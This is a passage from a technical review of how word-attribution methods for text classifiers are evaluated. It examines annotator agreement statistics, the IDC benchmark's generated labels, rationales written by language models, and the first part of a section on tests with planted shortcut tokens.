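Asking for "words" or "parts" made no consistent difference, but examples of whole phrases and the question about removal did.

The instruction also changed which method scored highest. Integrated gradients scored 0.05 higher than the plain gradient on the removal labels but 0.07 lower on the labels with phrase examples. Its kappa fell almost steadily as the share of words that workers labelled rose. Each method marked more words when workers had labelled more, so integrated gradients may rank its first few words well and later ones badly.

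Occlusion had no clear advantage on the removal labels, even though it also defines importance by removal. Its kappa of 0.34 there was its highest, but it got the same score for "parts that support", and both gradient methods scored higher. The words people think they would miss are evidently not the ones whose removal most affects the network.

These comparisons use 100 sentences and have no confidence intervals. Chiang and Lee also took the highest of the three workers' kappas for each sentence, which inflates all the scores. Most of the patterns in how workers labelled the film sentences did not appear in a second experiment with commonsense questions from CoS-E. The classifier for those questions was only 48.5% accurate, which may explain why the methods' scores also differed in that experiment.

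Workers agreed most when the instruction was about removal. Adding examples didn't increase agreement, and labels collected under different instructions mostly agreed poorly. A precise question therefore seems to work better than examples, at least for short opinions.

### Careless annotators

Before comparing instructions, Chiang and Lee varied the required approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that employers had accepted. They had warned workers that any submission without a labelled word would be rejected. Among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of submissions for the commonsense questions still had no labelled words. When the minimum was 95%, about 1.7% had none.

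Non-empty submissions could be just as useless. At every approval level, some workers labelled only the first words of a sentence, missed obviously important words, or selected stop words and punctuation seemingly at random. Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification didn't exclude such workers, so for the experiment with seven instructions, Chiang and Lee used ten trial tasks and chose reliable workers by hand.

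Their review found that none of ERASER's seven datasets came with both a description of the annotators' qualifications and the detailed instructions. DeYoung and colleagues required BoolQ workers to have more than 10,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 98%. That is stricter than any of the thresholds in the experiment, but it still reflects only past approvals.

### How far annotators agree

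DeYoung and colleagues report the following agreement for six of the ERASER datasets. MultiRC consists of reading-comprehension questions.

| Dataset | People per text | Texts | Compared with | Kappa | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3 | 199 | own majority | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.726 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 96 | own majority | 0.712 | 0.799 | 0.693 | 0.989 |
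| e-SNLI | 3 | 9,807 | own majority | 0.743 | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.853 |
| FEVER | 2 | 24 | existing labels | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.931 | 0.855 |
| MultiRC | 2 | 99 | existing labels | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.695 | 0.910 |
| CoS-E | 2 | 100 | existing labels | 0.619 | 0.654 | 0.626 | 0.792 |

The clinical trial reports have no agreement figure because only one medical professional labelled each report. DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement in all six datasets as substantial or better. For the first three rows, though, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote, which automatically raises agreement.

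If three people each label a random 20% of the words in a long text, the expected kappa between any two of them is zero. But a word that one person labels has a 36% chance of being labeled by at least one of the others, which puts it in the majority, while only 10.4% of all words are in the majority. Each person's kappa with the majority is therefore about 0.39, even though the labels are random.

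The effect is even clearer in the film reviews. With two annotators, a strict majority consists of the words both selected, so each annotator has selected every majority word and recall must be 1 unless the two have no words in common. Recall of 1 in 95 reviews and 0 in one would give the reported 0.989.

Precision is the informative number here, and a value of 0.693 means that the second annotator also selected about 69% of the words the first one did. F1 between the two annotators is the harmonic mean of their two precisions, so its average can't exceed 0.69, but the reported value is 0.80. The reported F1 and kappa together imply that each annotator selected somewhat over a third of the words. With that share and a precision of 0.693, kappa would be roughly 0.5 instead of the reported 0.71.

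Direct comparisons between people give lower figures than most in the table. Khaleel and colleagues asked two university-educated native English speakers to label 125 positive and 125 negative Amazon product reviews. The guidelines told them to ignore articles, focus on active verbs and consider each word independently. Their kappa was still only 0.39. They agreed on some key words, but each chose several that the other left out.

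Brandl and Eberle had three people label statements from Wikipedia that might support or contradict claims about climate change, a task called Climate-Fever. They first tried to recruit crowd workers, who struggled with the software and the task, and then trained two students and one of the authors in person. The annotators could mark each word as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. With all the statements pooled, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36. Some of the disagreement came from vague claims. For example, "The polar bear population has been growing" doesn't specify a period or a place, so it's unclear which statistics are relevant.

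Khaleel and colleagues expect higher agreement on phrases than on words. Results from a collection of news articles about forced labour, which Brandl and Eberle also used, are consistent with this. Two annotators selected passages in 100 of the articles, and their selections had an intersection over union of 0.73, equivalent to an F1 of 0.84 if computed over all selected words. But the subject and texts also differed, and long passages make agreement easier because two people who choose the same sentence agree on every word in it, including "the" and "of".

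*Learning to Explain* reports much higher agreement on film-review sentences, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 for two annotators. The annotators were checking words that a language model had already selected, and two people who both accept the model's selection agree perfectly even if they would have chosen different words on their own. The paper attributes the high agreement to clear words such as "excellent" and "terrible", but Amazon reviews contain such words too.

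A single kappa doesn't show why annotators disagree. It may be low only because one annotator selects more words than the other. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing patterns of disagreement. For word labels, a useful start would be to publish the share of words each annotator selected.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often assume that a system can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, by Boguslav and Cohen, reports six papers on language processing that make this claim, none of which cited a source. It also lists 20 published systems whose scores exceeded the agreement between annotators. Some of these comparisons are loose because they compare a system's F1 with the annotators' kappa.

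Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same statistic for both. They simulated two annotators who applied the same rule with random errors, and trained a model on their answers. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, but the model's kappa with them was about 0.35.

The reason is that a comparison of two annotators contains two people's errors, while a comparison of the model with one annotator contains mainly that annotator's errors. For example, say 20 words in a 100-word text are important by a standard that both annotators share. Each of them selects 16 of these words and, by mistake, 4 of the other 80. If their mistakes are independent, they will have 13 words in common on average. A method that marks exactly the 20 important words has 16 in common with each annotator.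 With 20 words on each side, chance gives 4 words in common, so

κ between the annotators = (13 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.56

κ between the method and one annotator = (16 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.75

The kappa a method could reach with either annotator is the square root of the kappa between the two annotators. This holds when errors are independent, both annotators are equally accurate, and everyone selects as many words as the shared standard does. For the Amazon annotators, it gives about √0.39 = 0.62. In the simulation by Richie and colleagues, it gives √0.16 = 0.40, slightly above the model's 0.35, because the simulated annotators were both unsure about the same borderline cases.

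Annotators may also differ consistently instead of making random errors. One may always include intensifiers such as "very" while another always leaves them out. A method that happens to follow one annotator's habits could then agree with that annotator perfectly. In the Amazon experiment, one set of algorithm-generated labels agreed better with the second annotator (0.41) than the first annotator did (0.39).

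In the simulations, agreement between the annotators still predicted the model's agreement with them, with a correlation of 0.48. Richie and colleagues also found that a model can fall below human agreement if it lacks information that the annotators use. This matters for attribution methods because, unlike most of the systems in these studies, they aren't meant to reproduce people's answers.

Random errors in the labels also shrink the differences between methods. In the 100-word example, each annotator's kappa with the shared standard is 0.75. If a method marks 20 words and its errors are unrelated to the annotator's, its expected kappa with the annotator is 0.75 times its kappa with the standard. Two methods with kappas of 0.40 and 0.20 against the standard would be expected to score 0.30 and 0.15 against the annotator. Their order stays the same, but detecting the difference takes more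 texts. Systematic errors are more harmful because they can reverse the order, as the different instructions did for integrated gradients and the plain gradient.

A fairer human baseline is one person's agreement with the combined labels of the others. In the example, the majority vote of three such annotators is more accurate than any one of them. A fourth annotator would have a kappa of 0.69 with this majority, and a perfect method would have 0.91. Comparing a method's agreement with the majority to the kappa of 0.56 between individual annotators would overstate how well the method does relative to people.

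Brandl and Eberle's kappas for Climate-Fever are hard to compare because they were calculated differently. The best language model's kappa of 0.24 with the people's combined labels is an average over claims, while the kappa of 0.36 between people comes from pooled words. Combining labels tends to raise the model's kappa and pooling words tends to raise the kappa between people, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than 0.12.

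### Combining several annotators

Researchers usually merge several people's labels into one set. In the invented review that began "The acting is wooden", suppose one annotator labels "wooden", "stale", "dull" and "tedious", a second labels "dull" and "tedious", and a third labels "stale", "completely" and "tedious". The method marks "tedious", "stale", "sequel", "wooden" and "hour", as before.

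| Rule | Labelled words | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by anyone (union) | 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Selected by at least two (majority) | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Selected by all three (intersection) | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

A stricter rule never adds a labelled word, so it cannot raise precision. Recall usually rises if the method is good at finding the words that everyone selects.

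The common threshold of 0.5 is ambiguous when the number of annotators is even. With two annotators, "at least half" gives the union of their selections and "more than half" gives the intersection. The result also depends on which annotators are counted. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) labels a word if at least half of the annotators who supplied a rationale selected it. If one of three annotators considered a post harmless and selected nothing, a word selected by only one of the other two has 50% of the votes and is labeled, but it would have 33% and not be labeled if all three were counted.

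*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares the union of annotators' selections with the intersection on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, each labeled by three people. Including words that only some annotators selected helped the classifiers, and the paper favors the union over relying on one annotator, who may select too little. But a word that helps in training doesn't necessarily belong in the reference labels, and the union also includes every annotator's mistakes. If each person selects 5% of the irrelevant words at random, the union contains about 14% of them with three annotators and 34% with eight.

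Soft labels record the share of annotators who selected each word, so no threshold is needed. In the example, "tedious" gets 1, "stale" and "dull" get 0.67, and "wooden" and "completely" get 0.33. The five words marked by the method have an average soft label of 0.40, which equals the method's average precision over the three annotators (0.60, 0.20 and 0.40). Soft labels preserve the disagreement between annotators and give a single careless annotator less influence than the union does.

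Muscato and colleagues tested such alternatives on HateXplain and on HateBRXplain, a set of Brazilian Instagram comments that two experts labelled. Krippendorff's alpha for the selected words was 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on HateBRXplain. One of their procedures jointly trains a classifier to predict the class and to direct its attention to the selected words. The table shows how well the attention weights matched human rationales after training on four kinds of labels.

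| Training labels | HateXplain: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer labels generally improve both classification and explanations, but these results only partly support that. Soft labels gave the best token F1 and AUPRC on HateXplain, while majority labels were best on all three measures for HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more. On HateXplain, training on randomly chosen words gave the highest IOU F1, so a high IOU F1 is weak evidence that the classifier learned anything from the words people chose.

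The training objective made a larger difference than the labels. With another way of penalising deviations from the soft labels, token F1 on HateXplain was 0.474 instead of 0.681. Each result comes from a single random seed. Each change of labels also produced a different classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how the scores of one fixed classifier and attribution method would change with the reference labels.

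People also disagree when they rate finished highlights. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible a classifier's highlights were in 40 HateXplain posts. For one sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

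## Labels generated by algorithms: the IDC benchmark

Khaleel and colleagues found that labelling words by hand took much longer than deciding the class of a whole document. Their benchmark, IDC, instead uses an algorithm that takes a collection of texts whose classes are known and works out which words count as reasons for each class. They call the resulting labels a pseudo ground truth. IDC has three label generators. One uses a trained classifier, one uses only word counts, and a hybrid combines them. Each produces a list of words for every class, and a word on the list for "negative" counts as labelled in any negative review that contains it.

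### Weighted gram activation

Weighted gram activation (WGA) gets its labels from a convolutional network with 50 filters for each window size (three, four and five words). Each filter computes a number, the feature value, for every phrase that fits its window, and the network classifies the text from each filter's highest value.

WGA uses only the training texts that the network classifies correctly. For each position j in such a text, it computes the gradient of the correct class with respect to every filter's feature value and keeps the largest gradient, δ[j]. With F[j,k] as the value of filter k, the relevance of the phrase at j is

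z[j] = max(0, Σₖ δ[j] · F[j,k])

The next step divides this relevance among the words of the phrase. Each word w gets

s(w) = (contribution of w to the filter's value / the filter's value for the phrase) · z[j]

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* that the words of a phrase can contribute very unequally to a filter's value. One of their filters, trained on reviews of electronics, had a value of 7.31 for "poorly designed junk", of which 5.47 came from "poorly", 0.97 from "designed" and 0.87 from "junk". If the phrase's relevance were 1 and were divided in the same proportions, the words would get 0.75, 0.13 and 0.12.

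WGA averages a word's scores over the window sizes and then over all correctly classified texts of a class. A word goes on the list for a class if its average there is at least α = 0.3 and exceeds its average for every other class by at least β = 0.25. With invented averages, the rule works as follows:

| Word | Average in positive reviews | Average in negative reviews | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
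| superb | 0.62 | 0.05 | positive |
| good | 0.48 | 0.20 | positive |
| funny | 0.45 | 0.30 | none (difference below β) |
| plot | 0.10 | 0.22 | none (both below α) |

Khaleel and colleagues describe the method as an adaptation of gradient times input, but the formula for z[j] multiplies every filter value by the largest gradient instead of by its own. Suppose two filters respond to a phrase with values 1 and 2, and their gradients are 0.5 and −0.4. Gradient times input gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the phrase counts slightly against the class. WGA gives 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so the phrase counts for it. The threshold β partly corrects this, because such a phrase tends to score highly for both classes.

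The thresholds also depend on the scale of the scores. The paper gives the averages as numbers between 0 and 1 but doesn't describe any step that would keep them in that range. Anyone applying WGA to new texts would have to guess the scaling or look in the published code.

WGA's labels reflect both the words a network relies on and the reasons an expert would give. For example, an actor's name can pass both thresholds if it appears only in positive reviews and the network relies on it. No expert would call the name a reason for a good review, so it doesn't fit the benchmark's own definition of an interpretation feature.

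### The mixed-integer program

The second generator chooses words without a classifier, by solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each word has a variable for each class, equal to 1 if the word is on that class's list and 0 if not.

The candidates are the words with the highest TF-IDF, a score that favours words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection. The program then looks for the lists that minimise

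Σ over texts d of (the number of words in d that are on another class's list)

under two constraints:

- A word may be on the list of at most one class.
- Every training text must contain at least one word from its own class's list.

Suppose a collection contains three reviews: the positive "superb acting, moving story" and "a superb western", and the negative "dull acting". Putting "superb" on the positive list satisfies the second constraint for both positive reviews with no penalty. Putting "acting" on that list would add a penalty of 1, because the word also occurs in the negative review.

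Khaleel and colleagues want the smallest possible lists, but the formula they print has no term for size. "Moving", "story" and "western" occur in no negative review, so adding them to the positive list carries no penalty. A list with only "superb" and a list with all four words are equally good solutions, and which one the solver returns depends on the solver.

The program Khaleel and colleagues adapted, from *Continual Rare-Class Recognition with Emerging Novel Subclasses* (Nguyen, Wang and Akoglu, 2019), doesn't have this gap because it includes the number of chosen words in the quantity to be minimised. It can also exempt some documents from the coverage constraint, at a penalty, because Nguyen and colleagues considered it too strict to cover every document. IDC's version has no exemptions, so a single review without a usable word can make the problem unsolvable. To reach a solution,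 Khaleel and colleagues discarded documents with fewer than five words, presumably counting only words among the 3,000 candidates. This left about 2,000 film reviews.

The original application was also easier, because topics have their own vocabulary. A reviewer, by contrast, can praise a film without using any word typical of praise. Nguyen and colleagues were exploring documents about corporate risks, and for cyber attacks the program found words such as "password", "cyberattack" and "malware". Its general list of risk words covered 98.6% of the risk documents.

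### The hybrid

The hybrid selects the candidate words using WGA's relevance scores instead of TF-IDF, then runs the same program. Khaleel and colleagues expected these candidates to be more closely tied to the classes. The hybrid used about 7,000 film reviews, but it has the same constraints as the program and also doesn't account for the length of the lists.

### One class per word

All three generators assign a word to at most one class for the whole collection. If "good" is on the positive list, it stays positive in "not good". In a negative review that contains this phrase, "good" has no label, and "not" is labeled only if it is on the negative list.

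Even a simple convolutional network can treat the phrase "not good" differently from its individual words. Jacovi and colleagues found that filters often respond to one family of phrases and suppress the negated versions. An attribution method that correctly identifies a network's reliance on "not good" would get a false positive for "good".

The comparison with annotators couldn't expose this weakness, because the guidelines required them to consider each word independently. Annotators who did so were making nearly the same kind of judgment that the word lists encode.

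The score for a misclassified text can also depend on which class's labels are used. For a review like the Steve Martin one, the same marked words could score well against labels for the predicted class and zero against labels for the true class. The paper doesn't state which class it used in its main comparison or whether it left out misclassified reviews. *QUACKIE* (2020), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, warns that if misclassified texts are included, a more accurate classifier can raise the scores even when the attribution method hasn't improved.

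### Agreement with two annotators

Khaleel and colleagues compared the generated labels with those of the two people who had labelled 250 Amazon product reviews. The kappa between those two people was 0.39.

| Generator | Kappa with first annotator | Kappa with second annotator | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.335 |
| MILP | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.115 |

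They take the 0.41 as a sign of high confidence in WGA's labels because it exceeds the agreement between the two human annotators. But the difference is only 0.02, there are no confidence intervals, and WGA agreed much less with the first annotator.

WGA may be better than its mean kappa suggests. If both annotators and WGA approximate one shared standard and make independent errors, the kappa between any two of them is roughly the product of their kappas with the standard. The three observed values (0.39, 0.26 and 0.41) then imply kappas with the standard of about 0.50 for the first annotator, 0.78 for the second and 0.52 for WGA, which would make WGA about as good as the weaker annotator. Independent errors are a strong assumption, though, because a word list makes the same mistake every time a word occurs.

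The labels from the other two generators barely agree with people. Khaleel and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, since the solver could handle only 5,000 Amazon reviews and 2,000 candidate words. That may be part of the reason, but with more data the solver would still be free to choose among equally good lists, and the program would have more reviews to cover.

The abstract says this human check used film reviews, but it used product reviews. The comparison of attribution methods relies on the film-review labels, which no human checked.

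### Six attribution methods on film reviews

For the main comparison, Khaleel and colleagues trained their convolutional classifier on 10,662 short film reviews, half of them positive, holding out 20% for testing. They scored six attribution methods against each set of labels. "Saliency" is the plain gradient, and P and R stand for precision and recall.

| Method | WGA: kappa | P | R | MILP: kappa | P | R | Hybrid: kappa | P | R |
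|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Saliency | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
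| Hierarchical attention | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The abstract names LRP and the "gradient-by-input" methods as the winners, but the paper also describes the top four methods as comparable and only marginally different. They are comparable, since their kappas under WGA lie within 0.01 of each other. If kappa had a standard deviation of 0.4 across the roughly 2,100 test reviews, each method's mean would have a standard error of about 0.009, nearly as large as that gap.

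Hierarchical attention is hard to compare with the other methods. The convolutional classifier has no attention layer, so the scores are attention weights from a different kind of network. The low kappa of hierarchical attention could mean that attention weights are poor explanations, or that this other network relied on different words than the convolutional classifier did.

### Why four methods tie

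On a network this simple, most of the top methods compute almost the same thing, so their nearly equal scores are not independent confirmation that they find the right words.

The equivalence of LRP and gradient times input also holds for this network. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, prove it for networks with piecewise linear units, including the step that keeps only each filter's highest value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, add that DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros equals LRP if such a network has no biases (constants added to its sums).

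Integrated gradients joins them under the same conditions. Without biases, multiplying all the embeddings by a positive number α multiplies the output before the final conversion to probabilities by α too:

f(αv) = α · f(v), so ∇f(αv) = ∇f(v)

The gradient is therefore the same along the line from zero to the text, so averaging it changes nothing and integrated gradients equals gradient times input. In a real network, biases and nonzero baselines make the two methods differ slightly.

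Ancona and colleagues observed this convergence on film reviews with a very shallow network. All the methods they tested were equivalent, including one that removes a single input at a time, because each word contributed to the output almost independently of its context. The four methods that tie in IDC might score differently on a deeper network. Grad-CAM is the only one of the four that these proofs don't cover, and its coarse map surprisingly picks out single words as precisely as LRP does.

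Saliency corresponds to the gradient, while the four leading methods estimate how much each input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, where the final capital is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the gradient is larger for the second, since an extra dollar there earns more. But the first contributed $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000.

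The sign of a saliency score also matters, because IDC's lists contain reasons for one class. A score based on absolute values would produce false positives for strong words that count against that class. The paper doesn't state how each gradient was reduced to one number. That choice made the difference between poor and near-perfect precision in the planted-word experiments of Bastings and colleagues.

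### Does WGA favour its relatives?

WGA derives its labels from gradients multiplied by feature values, in the same kind of network that the attribution methods then explain. (The paper doesn't state whether it was the same trained network.) A method that does a similar calculation should agree with these labels even if an expert would choose different words.

The resemblance to LRP is especially close because WGA divides a phrase's relevance among its words by the same proportional rule as LRP, apart from the bias. The kappa of 0.59 therefore partly measures how well LRP's scores for one review agree with an average of LRP-like scores over many reviews.

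The MILP uses no classifier, yet its labels lead to nearly the same ranking: the same four methods tie at the top, saliency comes next and hierarchical attention is last. This is good evidence that WGA's construction doesn't account for the whole gap. But the gap is smaller with the MILP's labels. Saliency's kappa is 56% of LRP's under WGA, 61% under the hybrid and 68% under the MILP. Bias from the classifier would produce this pattern, but differences in the number and quality of the labels could too.

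The value of the MILP's support depends on what its labels represent. Their mean kappa against people on product reviews is 0.08, so they are poor evidence about an expert's reasons. But they aren't random, since an attribution method reached 0.25 against them. They record which words separate the classes in the training texts, and training on those texts favors classifiers that use such words. Agreement with the labels may therefore be better evidence about the classifier than about plausibility, although it can't show that this particular network learned to use any particular word.

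WGA's labels resemble people's choices, which the MILP's hardly do, but only the MILP's labels are independent of the methods under test. Both sets of labels support the modest conclusion that the contribution-based methods beat saliency as configured here.

### Missing details and inconsistent rows

The paper leaves out several details that affect the scores:

- how it cut the attribution scores into marked and unmarked words
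- whether it pooled the counts over all reviews or averaged the scores of single reviews
- which tokens it counted, for instance whether punctuation was among them
- how much the results vary between reviews or training runs

The published numbers allow a check on the pooling. For pooled counts, kappa, precision P and recall R together determine the prevalence. Solving the formula that links them gives

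π = (2PR − κ(P + R)) / (2R(1 − κ))

All methods face the same labels on the same texts, so every row should give the same π. Under WGA, the saliency row gives

π = (2 · 0.40 · 0.53 − 0.33 · 0.93) / (2 · 0.53 · 0.67) = 0.165

and the LRP row gives 0.214. Rounding can't explain the difference. Allowing for every value that would round to the published figures, the saliency row implies a prevalence of about 15 to 18%, and the LRP row 19 to 24%. These ranges don't overlap, so the two rows cannot come from one pooled set of labels. The hybrid's rows conflict in the same way (15 to 18% against 20 to 23%). The MILP's rows are compatible with a single prevalence of about 6 or 7%.

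The mismatch could come from averaging the scores over reviews, since the formula doesn't hold for averages. It could also come from scoring each method on a different set of reviews or tokens, which would be more serious because the methods' scores would not be directly comparable.

The size of the training set is also unclear. Khaleel and colleagues report using 60% of the reviews for training, which is about 6,400, but they list 8,000 training documents for WGA and 7,000 for the hybrid. They may have also used the validation reviews, which would bring the total to about 8,500.

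### The removal test

Although IDC aims to avoid measures based on confidence, Khaleel and colleagues use one to validate their labels. They deleted all the labelled words of the correct class from correctly classified test reviews and computed

score = average of [y − max(0, y − y′) / y]

where y is the classifier's confidence in the full review and y′ its confidence after the deletion. The score was 0.75 without any deletion, 0.52 for WGA's labels, 0.57 for the MILP's and 0.61 for the hybrid's.

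A lower score means that the deleted words mattered more, so the order from best to worst should be WGA, MILP, hybrid. The paper instead ranks the hybrid second with 0.61 and calls the MILP's 0.57 the worst result.

The formula is odd because it subtracts a relative drop from an absolute confidence. If confidence falls from 0.60 to 0.10, the score is 0.60 − 0.83 = −0.23, although the paper describes the score as lying between zero and one. The results can still be interpreted, because the score with nothing deleted is the average confidence, 0.75. Each method's distance below 0.75 is therefore its average relative drop, which is 23% for WGA, 18% for the MILP and 14% for the hybrid.

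These drops don't account for how many words each generator labels, although the paper's stated criterion is a large drop from a small set of words. If the prevalences calculated above are roughly right, WGA deleted about 15 to 24% of the words to get a drop of 23%, while the MILP deleted only 6 or 7% to get a drop of 18%. By the paper's criterion, the MILP's labels may be the best of the three. The test also has no control that deletes the same number of random words, so part of each drop may come from the damage to the text.

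### Labels written by language models

Language models can label words in context, so they avoid giving "good" the same class everywhere. *Learning to Explain* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write rationales for two datasets that had none: SST-2, which contains short sentences from film reviews, and CoLA, which contains grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

The first step was to compare four language models on HateXplain, whose posts have human rationales. People then labelled 30 examples for each new dataset to help refine the instructions, and Claude labelled the training texts. Dropping the texts that Claude misclassified left 5,971 training sentences for SST-2 and 2,426 for CoLA.

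With the chosen instructions, Claude's labels had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77 against human labels on SST-2, so Claude selected about a third more words than people did. On CoLA, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.92. Grammatical errors are probably easier to locate than the source of an opinion. These figures may be too high, because so few sentences had human labels and the best of seven prompts was chosen on the same kind of data.

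The paper reports an alpha of 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA. According to the main text, the two annotators labelled the test sets independently, but the appendix says they verified Claude's rationales, on 195 and 51 texts. Verification alone could account for the 0.84. Suppose both people accept Claude's words unchanged in three quarters of the texts, and in the rest agree only as well as the two Amazon annotators did. Their average agreement would be 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 0.39 = 0.85. A much better test would be to have two people label the words before seeing Claude's choice.

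*LIME-LLM* (2026) uses the same three datasets and also uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write rationales where the training data had none. It evaluates the explanations on test texts with human annotations. This is sensible because errors in the model-written rationales can't directly raise the test scores.

Grammar can also supply labels that depend on context. In *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025) labelled about 21,000 requests to chatbots by parsing each sentence and selecting its main verb, the verb's object and certain related words. For a question about where to watch a particular television show, the labelled words are "watch television show".

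To check these labels, three language experts guessed the user's intention from only the selected words in 200 requests from each of two datasets. They were right 96.3% of the time on one dataset and 97.8% on the other. This test is stronger than asking people whether a selection looks reasonable, because an empty or misleading selection would lead to wrong guesses. It shows that the selected words are enough for a person to identify the intention, but a classifier might still rely on something else. BERT, for example, tended to associate the word "airport" with the common class of questions about airports, even when the user was asking about aircraft.

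### Explainers trained on labels

With a large number of labels, researchers can train an explainer to reproduce them. ExpNet, the explainer in *Learning to Explain*, is a small network that scores each token using 24 of BERT's attention weights. These are the weights, in both directions, between that token and the special token from which BERT computes the class, for each of the 12 attention heads in the last layer. ExpNet was trained on the labels of two datasets, with BERT held fixed, and tested on the third.

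| Explainer | SST-2 (F1) | CoLA (F1) | HateXplain (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet has the highest F1 on all three datasets, but the comparison favours it because it can vary the number of words it marks, while the other methods must always mark 3 words on SST-2, 15 on CoLA and 9 on HateXplain.

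On CoLA, 15 words is nearly always the whole sentence. Several methods have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about 0.216, so the prevalence must also be about 0.216. Marking every word would give an F1 of 2 · 0.216 / 1.216 = 0.355, almost exactly what the best of the 12 methods gets. The CoLA results therefore don't show how well these methods rank words.

The F1 reported for random marking on CoLA, which is higher than that of all 12 methods, can't be right. The paper used pooled counts, and with those the expected F1 of random marking can never exceed that of marking every word. The random scores for CoLA and HateXplain may have been swapped.

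On SST-2, ExpNet leads by F1 but probably not by kappa. It marks more than twice as many words as are labelled, with a precision of 0.285 and a recall of 0.660. The best competitor, GAE, which combines attention with gradients, has a precision of 0.391 and a recall of 0.316. Judging by the random baseline, about 26% of words are labelled, which would give ExpNet a kappa of about 0.06 and GAE a kappa of about 0.15. GAE has the higher kappa whenever more than 13% of words are labelled.

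Even a large and fair advantage would need careful interpretation, because ExpNet is trained to choose the words that annotators chose, not to find the words that BERT relied on. It also learns only from texts that BERT classified correctly. If BERT called a review positive because of an actor's name, ExpNet could highlight "wonderful" and get full marks. A high score against human labels is therefore evidence that the training worked, and *Learning to Explain* acknowledges that the output should be read as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns".

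Other researchers train the classifier itself to match the labels. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya added a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the integrated-gradients score of word i, tᵢ is 1 if the word is labelled and 0 if not, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They trained five kinds of network on two datasets, with and without it. When they explained the networks with integrated gradients, the penalty raised token F1 in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.315 to 0.346 for BERT on requests about air travel.

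However, comprehensiveness fell in eight of the ten comparisons, including from 0.49 to 0.45 for the same BERT model. After training, deleting the top-ranked words usually changed the prediction less, even though those words matched the labels better. Sufficiency improved in nine of the ten, so the two deletion tests give conflicting evidence on whether the explanations became less faithful. Since the penalty changes the network, a change in either measure may also reflect a different classifier rather than more or less faithful explanations.

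*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) similarly found that supervision can make attention weights more plausible, to some extent, without reducing accuracy. So two classifiers can be equally accurate even if one's highlights look more like a human's. Researchers who have trained a classifier on word labels can't tell from its agreement with the same kind of labels whether it now relies on those words or has only learned to highlight them.

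## Labels known by construction: planted words and controlled sentences

Researchers can test whether an attribution method finds the words a classifier relies on by deciding in advance which words those will be. They can insert words into the training texts that determine the class, or build sets of sentences that differ in only a few words. The resulting labels don't depend on anyone's opinion about what makes a good reason.

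### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues plant shortcuts made of artificial tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts. Call the tokens N, P and C. There are three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** N makes a text negative and P makes it positive.
- **Token in context:** N and P have these effects only if C is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both N and P, and whichever comes first determines the class.

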